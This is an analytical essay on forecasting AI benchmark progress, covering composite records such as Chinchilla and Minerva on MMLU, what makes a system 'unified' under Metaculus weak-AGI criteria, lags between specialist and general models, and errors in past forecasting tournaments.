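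The weakly general AI question shows where that reasoning can go wrong. A criterion may remain unmet because it is unlike the others, or because nobody has tried to meet it. Success on the SAT is good evidence of progress in reasoning, but little evidence of whether anyone will spend weeks on Montezuma's Revenge. Meeting one criterion may also make another harder to meet. Training on more exam papers could raise a model's SAT score but break the limit on SAT exams in its training data, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it easier to spot in a Turing test.

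### Chinchilla and Minerva

A composite record can also affect the forecast for a single benchmark that has several parts. MMLU was an example in July 2022, when Steinhardt made his forecasts.

Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but it averaged only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, known as MMLU-STEM. Google's Minerva, a version of the PaLM language model with extra training on technical text, scored 75.0% on those subjects when it took a majority vote over 16 answers (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*).

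Steinhardt worked out what a system with the better of the two abilities would score:

1. Minerva's lead in the science subjects is 75.0 − 54.9 = 20.1 points.
2. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, or a third, so the lead is worth 6.7 points on the whole test.
3. Adding this to Chinchilla's score gives 67.5 + 6.7 = 74.2%.

No system had scored 74.2%, but Steinhardt wrote that performance was "in some sense" already at that level, because all the necessary abilities existed somewhere.

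His base rate called for a gain of 10.8 points over the next year. The forecast depended on where he added it:

| Starting point | Score in 2022 | Forecast for June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla alone | 67.5% | 78.3% |
| Combined, with one answer per question from Minerva | 70.5% | 81.3% |
| Combined, with Minerva's majority vote | 74.2% | 85.0% |

The middle row uses the 63.9% that Lewkowycz and colleagues report for Minerva without voting. It shows that a composite record is open to the same disputes about eligibility as an ordinary one. More than half of the 6.7-point bonus came from allowing 16 attempts.

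Adding 10.8 points to 74.2% also mixes two kinds of record, because Steinhardt had calculated the rate from the scores of single systems, while 74.2% was the score of a combination of systems. A forecast of 85% therefore assumes that a single system will catch up with the combination and gain another 10.8 points within the year. If single systems stay 6.7 points behind the combination, the same rate gives 78.3%.

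Steinhardt gave about a 65% chance that someone would combine the two sets of abilities within a year. He saw an organisational obstacle because Google had built Minerva and DeepMind had built Chinchilla, so at least one of them would have to train a new model. Counting 65% of the 6.7 points gives a starting score of 71.9% and a forecast of 82.7%, close to his final median of 82%, which also reflected other considerations.

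The 74.2% could overstate what a combined system would score. Minerva's training on technical text might have cost it some ability in law or history, in which case a single model of the same size could not have had both sets of strengths. The figure could also be too low, because Steinhardt took the better model for science as a whole, and taking the better one in each of the 57 subjects can only raise the average. Some of that gain would be luck, since each subject has far fewer questions than the whole test.

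### Why the second factor has hardly any base rate

Steinhardt's 65% was a judgement. When estimating P(*A*), a forecaster can at least look at how fast scores have risen on each test. A base rate for P(*B* given *A*) would need many past cases in which separate systems had met every criterion by some date, and a record of how often one system had met them all.

Very few questions of this kind exist, and apart from the two on Metaculus, most are copies or looser versions. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* stood at 29% in March 2025, and one trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. But that market depended on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, not on whether a system met four thresholds. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes a bet by Gary Marcus, a cognitive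 scientist and critic of current AI, with ten requirements, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

Questions with a single criterion have also been slow to resolve. Besides those on MMLU and APPS, there is Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80%* (2021), which covers competition-level programming problems. It was still open in July 2025, with a median forecast of April 2027. A question that combines several such criteria can hardly resolve before the slowest of them is met.

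A handful of cases would not narrow the estimate much. If every success rate is considered equally likely at the start, one resolved question in which a single system succeeded would leave a 95% interval for the rate from 16% to 99%. Five successes out of five would still leave an interval from 54% to almost 100%.

Forecasters could also estimate the conditional probability directly, by saying how likely it is that one system will have met every threshold by the end of 2028 if separate systems have met them all by then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that prediction markets seldom offer such questions because the organisers must refund every bet if the condition fails, and because the questions attract few customers. AI forecasters avoid these problems, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional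 questions than on ordinary ones.

A researcher could instead build past cases from old benchmark results. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* compares Chinchilla with the best systems trained on each test's own examples:

| Common-sense test | Best specially trained system | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 93.9% | 80.8% |
| PIQA | 90.1% | 81.8% |
| WinoGrande | 91.3% | 74.9% |
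| BoolQ | 91.4% | 83.7% |

Suppose a question had required at least 90% on all four tests. By March 2022, systems had reached that score on each one, but Chinchilla had not reached it on any. At a threshold of 80%, Chinchilla would have passed three. At 75%, it would have missed only WinoGrande, by a tenth of a point, and at 74% it would have passed all four. The researcher chooses the threshold, so the same table can supply either a success or a failure for the base rate.

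Choosing thresholds before looking at the scores would reduce that freedom. The cases would still overlap, because one strong model can settle dozens of invented questions at once. A thousand combinations of the same few tests therefore contain far less information than a thousand separate cases. They would also come mostly from written tests, whereas the Metaculus questions also involve a video game and a robot that can build a model car.

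## Whether one system trails the best specialists

If separate systems have together passed every test in a question, the chance that one system has passed them all depends partly on how strictly the judges read "unified" and on how long general models take to match systems built for a single task.

### What "unified" means

Metaculus calls a system unified if it is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while playing a video game. The clause in the question on general AI, which Manifold reproduces, replaces the video game with assembling the model car. In both versions, the requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised sub-systems "cobbled together", and is not really an extra test of introspection.

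The definition combines a sign of unity, that the system can explain itself, with a rule that it must not be cobbled together from specialised parts. A system can satisfy one without the other. Suppose a developer connects a chatbot to a separate program that plays Montezuma's Revenge. If the program sends the chatbot a log of its moves, the chatbot can explain the play, including which room the player is in and which key comes next, even though the system is made of two specialised parts. Suppose instead that a single network learns to solve SAT problems and play the game but never learns to describe what it is doing. It satisfies the rule about construction, but a judge who insisted on explanations would reject it.

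Metaculus gives the explanations only as examples, so the rule about construction should probably take priority. Even then, reasonable judges could disagree about several kinds of system.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

Two people on an online forum argued about whether a company could meet a question's criteria for weakly general AI just by training a model on them. One of them, a critic of the question, gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-5 on SAT mathematics, WinoGrande sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) would then handle all three tasks, with no separate part for the game. The model could still explain its answers, but it might be no better at anything else. The critic thought fine-tuning on one task would probably make it worse at dissimilar ones.

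The defender replied that the criteria differ so much because a system that met all of them without being trained only for those tasks would have to be general enough for many others. A model trained only for the four tests, the defender argued, would not be what Metaculus calls "a single system applicable to many problems". The critic answered that this wording describes how a system is built, but doesn't mention what its developers trained it to do. The defender accepted this, but pointed out that nobody seemed to have built such a model even though it already looked possible.

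The rest of the question supports the critic's reading. It limits the number of SAT exams in the training data, explicitly allows training on other mathematics problems, and gives the system up to 100 hours to learn Montezuma's Revenge. These terms would make little sense if Metaculus had meant to forbid all training for the tests. The defender's reading is stronger when the fine-tuned model can do nothing else, because such a model is hard to call applicable to many problems.

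Fine-tuning a separate copy of the network for each test is a weaker case of a single system. The developer ends up with several sets of weights, and the copy that can play the game may not be the one that can pass the SAT. Most judges would probably count the copies as separate specialised systems, even though they started as the same network.

The critic also pointed out that if some forecasters would accept a fine-tuned model and others would not, the published combined date is not a forecast for either version of the question. Some traders also doubt that the criteria for general AI are demanding enough. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small market, the probability that they are too weak stood at 76%.

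### Tools, routers and votes

A model with a calculator is essentially one system, since the model controls when the calculator runs and nobody designed the calculator for the SAT. A model that passes Montezuma's Revenge to an agent trained on that game is much closer to what Metaculus wanted to exclude.

Many real set-ups fall between a single general system and a specialist. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* reports that language models which succeed at well-known games often rely on elaborate software written for the game. The software interprets what is happening, manages the model's memory and carries out its moves, and performance drops sharply without it. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers measure this dependence on six games by switching modules for perception, memory and reasoning on and off. If a score collapses without the perception module,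 the score depended partly on that module. A sensible rule would allow tools that a model can use on any task and exclude those written for a particular test.

A router is software that sends each request to one of several models. If it sends exam questions to one specialist model and the game to another, the system clearly isn't unified. Whether the system is unified is less obvious when all the models behind the router are general.

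IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a related problem on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with 122 tasks. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. But Fable's score covers only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. If Fable scored 50% on those 113, counting the other nine would put its score between 46.3% and 53.7%, depending on how well the fallback model did. Treating the fallback model as part of the system could therefore change Fable's score by up to 3.7 points in either direction, about two-thirds of the claimed lead.

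Minerva's 16 votes on each question all came from one model, so voting doesn't make it less unified. But according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some of the best AI forecasting systems combine language models from different companies. The models investigate different parts of a question, collect data and debate the answer. Such a system might qualify if every model in it could do every part.

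Accepting that argument would make unification almost meaningless, because anyone could package the record holders for each test together with instructions on when to use each model. The package would match the composite record within days. The unification lag is only worth forecasting if the definition excludes such packages.

### Four comparisons of specialists and general models

Most of the available evidence covers only how long a general model takes to match a specialist on one test, which is just part of the unification lag. This delay sets a minimum for the full lag. If a specialist passes the last remaining test in January and the first general model passes it in June, no general model can have passed all the tests before June. The full lag may be longer, because the model that passes in June may fail another test.

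In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three problems in algebra and number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the one in geometry. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold.

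The delay was therefore 12 months at most. The olympiad takes place once a year, so a general model that reached the standard in February 2025 would have had no new olympiad to attempt until July. Under the time limit for human contestants, which is nine hours in total, the general models were first. The 2025 models worked within that limit, while the 2024 systems needed up to three days for some problems.

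On ARC-AGI-2, the delay was much shorter. In February 2026, a purpose-built system by Johan Land reached 72.9%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a general model, reached 84.6% nine days later. The general model was therefore nine days behind for a question with a 70% threshold, but first for one with an 80% threshold. Land built his system around general language models, so its score also depended on general progress.

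The nine-day gap is also weak evidence of how fast general models improve, because it depends on when the two announcements were made. Suppose a new leading model appears exactly every seven weeks, the typical time between changes at the top of Epoch's index, and always beats the best specialist. A specialist record set on a random day would last three and a half weeks on average, and 18% of such records would last nine days or less.

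Montezuma's Revenge has a much longer history. The Verge Today's *Watch Google’s AI master the infamously difficult Atari game Montezuma’s Revenge* describes an early DeepMind agent that received rewards for exploring. In 2018, OpenAI researchers published a method that occasionally completed the first level, but they trained it on about two billion frames of play. At 60 frames a second, that is about 9,100 hours, or 91 times the 100-hour limit in the Metaculus question. It isn't clear that any specialist has explored all 24 rooms within that limit, and if none has, there is no lag to measure on this criterion.

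In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, whybyfire also treats this game as the only criterion left, and guesses that a larger version of Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, or a "frankensteined" version of another learning system could meet it. A "frankensteined" system might fail the requirement to be unified.

Recent results on other games make it more plausible that a general model could succeed. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the full 3D puzzle game without a walkthrough or scripted help. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But Portal is famous, and Astra's training data may have included descriptions of its puzzles. Neither result shows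 how long a general model would need to explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

Robot control is a newer case. RoboDojo tests how well an AI system can control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. Anthropic claimed, in an announcement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Fable 5.2 also outperformed "most AI systems built specifically to control robots", which suggests that at least one specialist is still ahead.

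| Test | Specialist | General model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics olympiad | 28 of 42 points, July 2024 | 35 of 42 points, July 2025 | 12 months or less |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 72.9%, February 2026 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 9 days at a 70% threshold |
| RoboDojo | At least one apparently still ahead | 64.9%, November 2026 | Not over |
| Montezuma's Revenge | First level completed in 2018, far over the time limit | No established result | Not over, or not started |

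### Different records, different models

General models also trail one another. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra held the record on ARC-AGI-3. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* also put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.9% to 55.8%. But Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, lower than several Claude models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra*.

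The records were still divided in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two new models. Hindustan Times gives these scores:

| Test | Claude 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% (Fable) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% (Fable) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% (Mythos) | 68.1% | 64.8% |
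| RoboDojo (robot control) | 64.9% (Fable) | 29.8% | Not given |

The first column is a hard case because Fable and Mythos could count as one system or two. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A judge who cared only about the weights could combine their results, but one who cared about what customers can use might not, since most customers have access only to Fable.

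By 17 November, a different model led in research. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the new GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of building interactive 3D scenes, on Terminal-Bench-Science, and on Artificial Analysis' own robotics test, where Astra scored 79 to Fable 5.2's 75. Fable 5.2 was ahead on difficult physics problems, factual knowledge and HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge.

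We would expect several models of similar ability to split the records. If three models are equally likely to lead each of four unrelated tests, the chance that one of them leads all four is 1 in 27. But a system can resolve a question with fixed thresholds by passing each threshold, even if it holds no records.

If a question requires 60% on FrontierSWE and 50% on AutomationBench, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon both pass. If it requires 65% and 52%, no model in the table passes both. Fable passes the first threshold but misses the second by 0.6 points, while Carbon passes only the second. Even if the AutomationBench threshold were Carbon's own score of 53.9%, Fable would be 2.5 points short, or about a month's progress at the pace of the well-known tests discussed earlier. The gap on RoboDojo between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is 35 points. Adding robot control to what Astra could already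 do would have been a much larger job for its developers.

A new model can also do worse than its predecessor on some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index but three points lower on its index of coding agents. Much of the decline came from a 14-point drop on one component, because the new model was more likely to leave out key facts. A company's new model could therefore pass the last threshold but fail one that its predecessor passed.

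### How closely scores move together

If one underlying ability determined every score, the best model would lead every test. Epoch AI makes roughly this assumption when it fits a single capability number to each of about 200 models, using scores from about 40 benchmarks. Epoch calls the assumption over-simplified and notes that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general.

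Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In a 2024 analysis of standard language benchmarks, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one factor explained about 80% of the variation between models, and three factors explained about 97%. Each factor is a weighted combination of the test scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible.

The remaining 20% of the variance is larger than it sounds. Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and so a variance of 100. If the general factor explains 80 of that, the remaining variance of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Two such tests will have a correlation of 0.8 if their unexplained parts are uncorrelated.

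Forecasters mostly care about the leading models, which differ much less in general ability. If general ability gives their scores a standard deviation of only 2 points, the variance it explains is 4, and the correlation between the two tests becomes:

4 / (4 + 20) = 0.17

Scores on the same two tests can therefore correlate strongly across all models but hardly at all among the best ones. This would explain why Gemini 4 Carbon is 2.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench but 8.7 points behind on FrontierSWE. Under Epoch's formula, the model with the higher capability number should score higher on both. Noise and differences in testing could also account for some of the reversal.

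A forecaster estimating the chance of unification should therefore be wary of correlations calculated across models of different ages and sizes, because they mainly show that large new models beat small old ones.

### Written tests and everything else

Some people think that combining abilities in one system now takes almost no extra work. Developers no longer build a separate system for each subject, so a single new model contains the gains in mathematics, programming and science.

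Ethan Mollick's tests of Fable 5.2, described in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* on One Useful Thing, support part of this view. He asked the model to turn a keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for this, but Fable read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games for it on the first attempt. He also asked it to start a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose one, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales reps.

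Yet Mollick calls the model only "almost" AGI. His definition covers intellectual tasks that people do on a computer and excludes work in the physical world and with other people. Even within those limits, he finds important areas where the model is well behind humans. The model car and the Turing test for general AI involve much of what his definition excludes.

According to Live Science, ARC Prize's organisers also warn that the closed, deterministic puzzles in their benchmark do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. This warning applies more to the model car than to Montezuma's Revenge, which also takes place in a small closed world. RoboDojo is more relevant to the car, and Fable's 37-point gain in ten weeks suggests that robot control can improve very fast. thezvi quotes Anthropic's examples of Fable controlling real robots, including unscrewing a bottle cap and solving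 a puzzle cube. Assembling a detailed car from written instructions is a much longer job, and small mistakes can accumulate.

Johnson reports that in a March 2025 study of the Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. GPT-4.5 does not hold the recent records in programming, research or robot control. A newer model might fool judges just as often, but someone would have to test it to find out.

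A lag of a few months seems a reasonable guess for written tests that companies run on every new model. There is much less evidence for estimating the lag when a question also includes a physical task or an adversarial conversation. Adding one such criterion can matter more than adding several written ones.

The four comparisons above don't supply a base rate for either kind of question. Two of them ended with a general model in front, one after about 12 months and the other after nine days, an average of just over six months. That average leaves out RoboDojo and Montezuma's Revenge, where the lag hasn't ended and may not even have begun. Leaving out unfinished cases makes the typical lag look shorter than it is, and cases where a general model suddenly overtakes a specialist are also the most likely to make the news. A usable base rate would need a list of specialist records drawn up before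 anyone knew which ones general models would match, with the unmatched records kept in the count.

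## How unclear records have affected forecasts

Questions in forecasting contests since 2021 have had errors in the starting score, the rate of progress or the rules for resolving them, and sometimes in all three.

### Hypermind, 2021 to 2022

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prize money. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four tests for 30 June in each of the next four years. Besides MATH and MMLU, the tests were Something Something v2, in which a model recognises actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10, in which it classifies small images altered to fool it.

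| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals had been the right width and the tests independent, the chance of two or more misses out of four would have been about 5%.

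The forecasters had the right starting score on MATH, 6.9%, but they underestimated the rate of progress. They expected a gain of 5.8 points in one year, and the actual gain was 43.4. Their forecast for June 2025 was 52%, so almost all the progress they expected over four years happened in the first.

The forecast's error also depended on the deadline. If the round had closed a day earlier, before Minerva's result, the same forecast would have been 5.8 points too high.

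One reader of the results argued that the starting score on MATH should have made forecasters less certain, because researchers had tried only a few models and had not let them write out their reasoning or vote over several answers. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted to making this argument in hindsight.

The starting score could explain part of the error on MMLU. The best score Steinhardt counted at the time was 48.9%, although a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 had already reached 53.9%. The forecast implied a gain of 8.2 points from the lower score. The same gain from the higher score would have given a forecast of 62.1% and roughly halved the error.

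Hypermind's interface added to the problem by capping the standard deviation of forecasts on some questions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result. He had not reached the cap on MATH, and he thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without it.

Low pay may not explain the forecasters' errors. The average prize was only about $20 per question, but Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast made with software that let them draw any curve. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

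### The forecasts for June 2023

After that round, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Two results are too few to show that his probabilities were reliable.

His reasoning was less accurate than his forecast. For MATH, he found it easy to imagine known improvements adding about 14 points. He forgot that companies would train larger models on more data, which made his estimate too low. He also didn't consider that the next record-holder might have less specialised training than Minerva, which made it too high. (OpenAI fine-tuned its model on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. A token is a word or part of a word.)

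The Metaculus crowd was further off on MATH. Its median forecast for *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The question resolved at 69.6%, so the median was 6.7 points too high. If OpenAI's score of 78.2% had not been disqualified over training data, the median would have been 1.9 points too low.

Hypermind's crowd forecast for MMLU was far off for a second time. In July 2022, the crowd's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated for Chinchilla and Minerva combined. GPT-4 then set a record far outside the crowd's range.

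Some people knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, including one participant who declined to forecast the benchmark for that reason. Everyone else started from a published record that no longer reflected the best existing model, and they could not have found the newer score in papers or on leaderboards.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasts. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

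The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
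| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave the outcomes two to four times as much probability.

The superforecasters' error on MATH came partly from an outdated starting score. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Minerva had come out close to that stage's deadline. The experts were less pessimistic, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva in time.

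All the forecasters could correct the starting score before the tournament closed in October, but their final forecasts still looked low. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. It gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed the experts' final 95th percentile, and a 30% chance for MMLU. All four probabilities should have been about 5%. By the time the tournament closed, the rate of progress the forecasters expected was probably a bigger problem than their starting score.

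Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that simple forecasting rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore a poor reason to trust them on AI benchmarks. A no-change forecast for MATH made in early June 2022 would have predicted 6.9%. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all subjects, so the overall result also doesn't show how they differed on AI.

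### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 partway through this period. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 forecasters in the final ranking answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

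Epoch AI compares the medians with the outcomes on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Record before o3 | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | Unchanged | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | Unchanged | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it combined two sets of forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that the median was around 30 points too low before o3 was announced and around 10 points too high afterward. The survey's forecast would have been about 10% if it had closed the day before the announcement, and about 50% if it had opened the day after. The accuracy of the overall median therefore depended on how many people happened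 to answer in each period.

Both starting scores also had problems. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the outcome came from Epoch's, where o3's best score was about 18.7%. The median forecast of 40% implied a gain of 16 points over OpenAI's figure. The same gain from Epoch's more comparable score would have given a less accurate forecast of 34.7%.

The organisers did not accept o3's 71.7% as the SWE-bench Verified record, because Binksmith and colleagues understood it to be the best of five attempts and their rules allowed only one. They put the record at 62% in December 2024. A forecaster could have started from 55%, 62% or 71.7%. The median forecast of 88% implied gains of 33, 26 or 16 points from these scores, and the actual gains were 26, 19 and 9 points. The median forecast was about 7 points too high whichever starting score was used.

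They may also have overestimated how high scores could go. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems at least once. For the median forecast to be right, one system would have had to do slightly better than all of those models combined. Epoch estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, but OpenAI's later audit implied at least 16%.

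The scenario *AI 2027* made a similar forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario may have been about right on the rate of progress but started from too high a score, which would make the gain of only 2.5 points look like a sudden slowdown. The 72% looks like o3's score, rounded. If so, the comparable record under a one-attempt rule was 62%, and adding the predicted 13 points gives 75%.

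Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The organisers told forecasters that the record was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points over the stated record, and it was 20 points too low. Adding the same gain to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error.

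Epoch AI read forecasters' explanations and found two likely causes for the rest. Some forecasters had not extrapolated the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tasks because these could bring more scrutiny, a reasonable concern about the record that turned out to be wrong.

RE-Bench scores models on seven machine-learning problems, where 0 is the performance of the provided code and 1 is that of an expert's reference solution. The median forecast of 1.1 was very close to the result of 1.13, but that result covers only five of the seven problems. An average of 0.6 on the other two would have lowered the model's score to 0.98, and an average of 1.5 would have raised it to 1.24. Epoch AI notes that the result comes from Gemini 3 Pro and that newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher if tested.

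OSWorld measures how well a system carries out everyday computer tasks. The organisers first put the outcome at 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

Epoch AI reports that a July update to OSWorld changed most of its tasks, and that about 10% of tasks use live data from the web. On Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, traders argued about whether scores on the new version, OSWorld-Verified, should count. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 26% to 28% on the old version and about 36% on the new one, while an OpenAI system had dropped from 36% to about 31%. Nobody could therefore convert scores between versions by adding a fixed number.

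Lifland, who was responsible for resolving the survey, initially said that the answer should be based on the original version, using an estimate if necessary. The market eventually resolved to the 70–80% band, and one trader concluded that scores on the new version had counted after all. It would have resolved to the band below if the organisers' first figure of 66.3% had been used.

In June 2025, a separate group of 11 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 72.3%, within half a percentage point of the revised outcome. But they forecast before the July update, so they were predicting scores on a largely different set of tasks.

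Participants in the AI Digest survey could give an 80% interval with each answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the share expected from well-calibrated forecasters. Only about 130 to 150 people gave usable intervals for each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the other participants.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions cover the whole year, so any ranking before the end of December is provisional.

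Some separate forecasts for 2026 already look too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The record was 4 hours 49 minutes, so her forecast implied a doubling about every five months.

Cotra writes in *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that this forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. METR had by then measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the forecast allowed for only one more doubling in the rest of the year.

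The measured rate had changed too, partly because METR had revised its test. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They did so because METR's new version of the test showed a faster trend than the old one, and because of new models and further analysis of the existing data.

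Cotra's forecast may also be hard to resolve. She noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and those tasks would change what the number means.

The starting score for a forecast in a Forecasting Research Institute survey went out of date before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, a panel forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

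| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Multiple of the old record | Multiple of the new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2.0 | 0.97 |

The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public's forecast for December was already too low before the survey closed. If the experts still expected the record to multiply by 2.3 after 8 May, their forecast should have risen to about 7 hours.

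An outdated record can't explain the panel's longer forecasts. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Reaching eight hours from 3.1 takes 1.4 doublings, or about six months at the pace Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated. Even from 1.5 hours, it takes only 2.4 doublings, or less than a year. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply, or doubted that METR could measure such long tasks.

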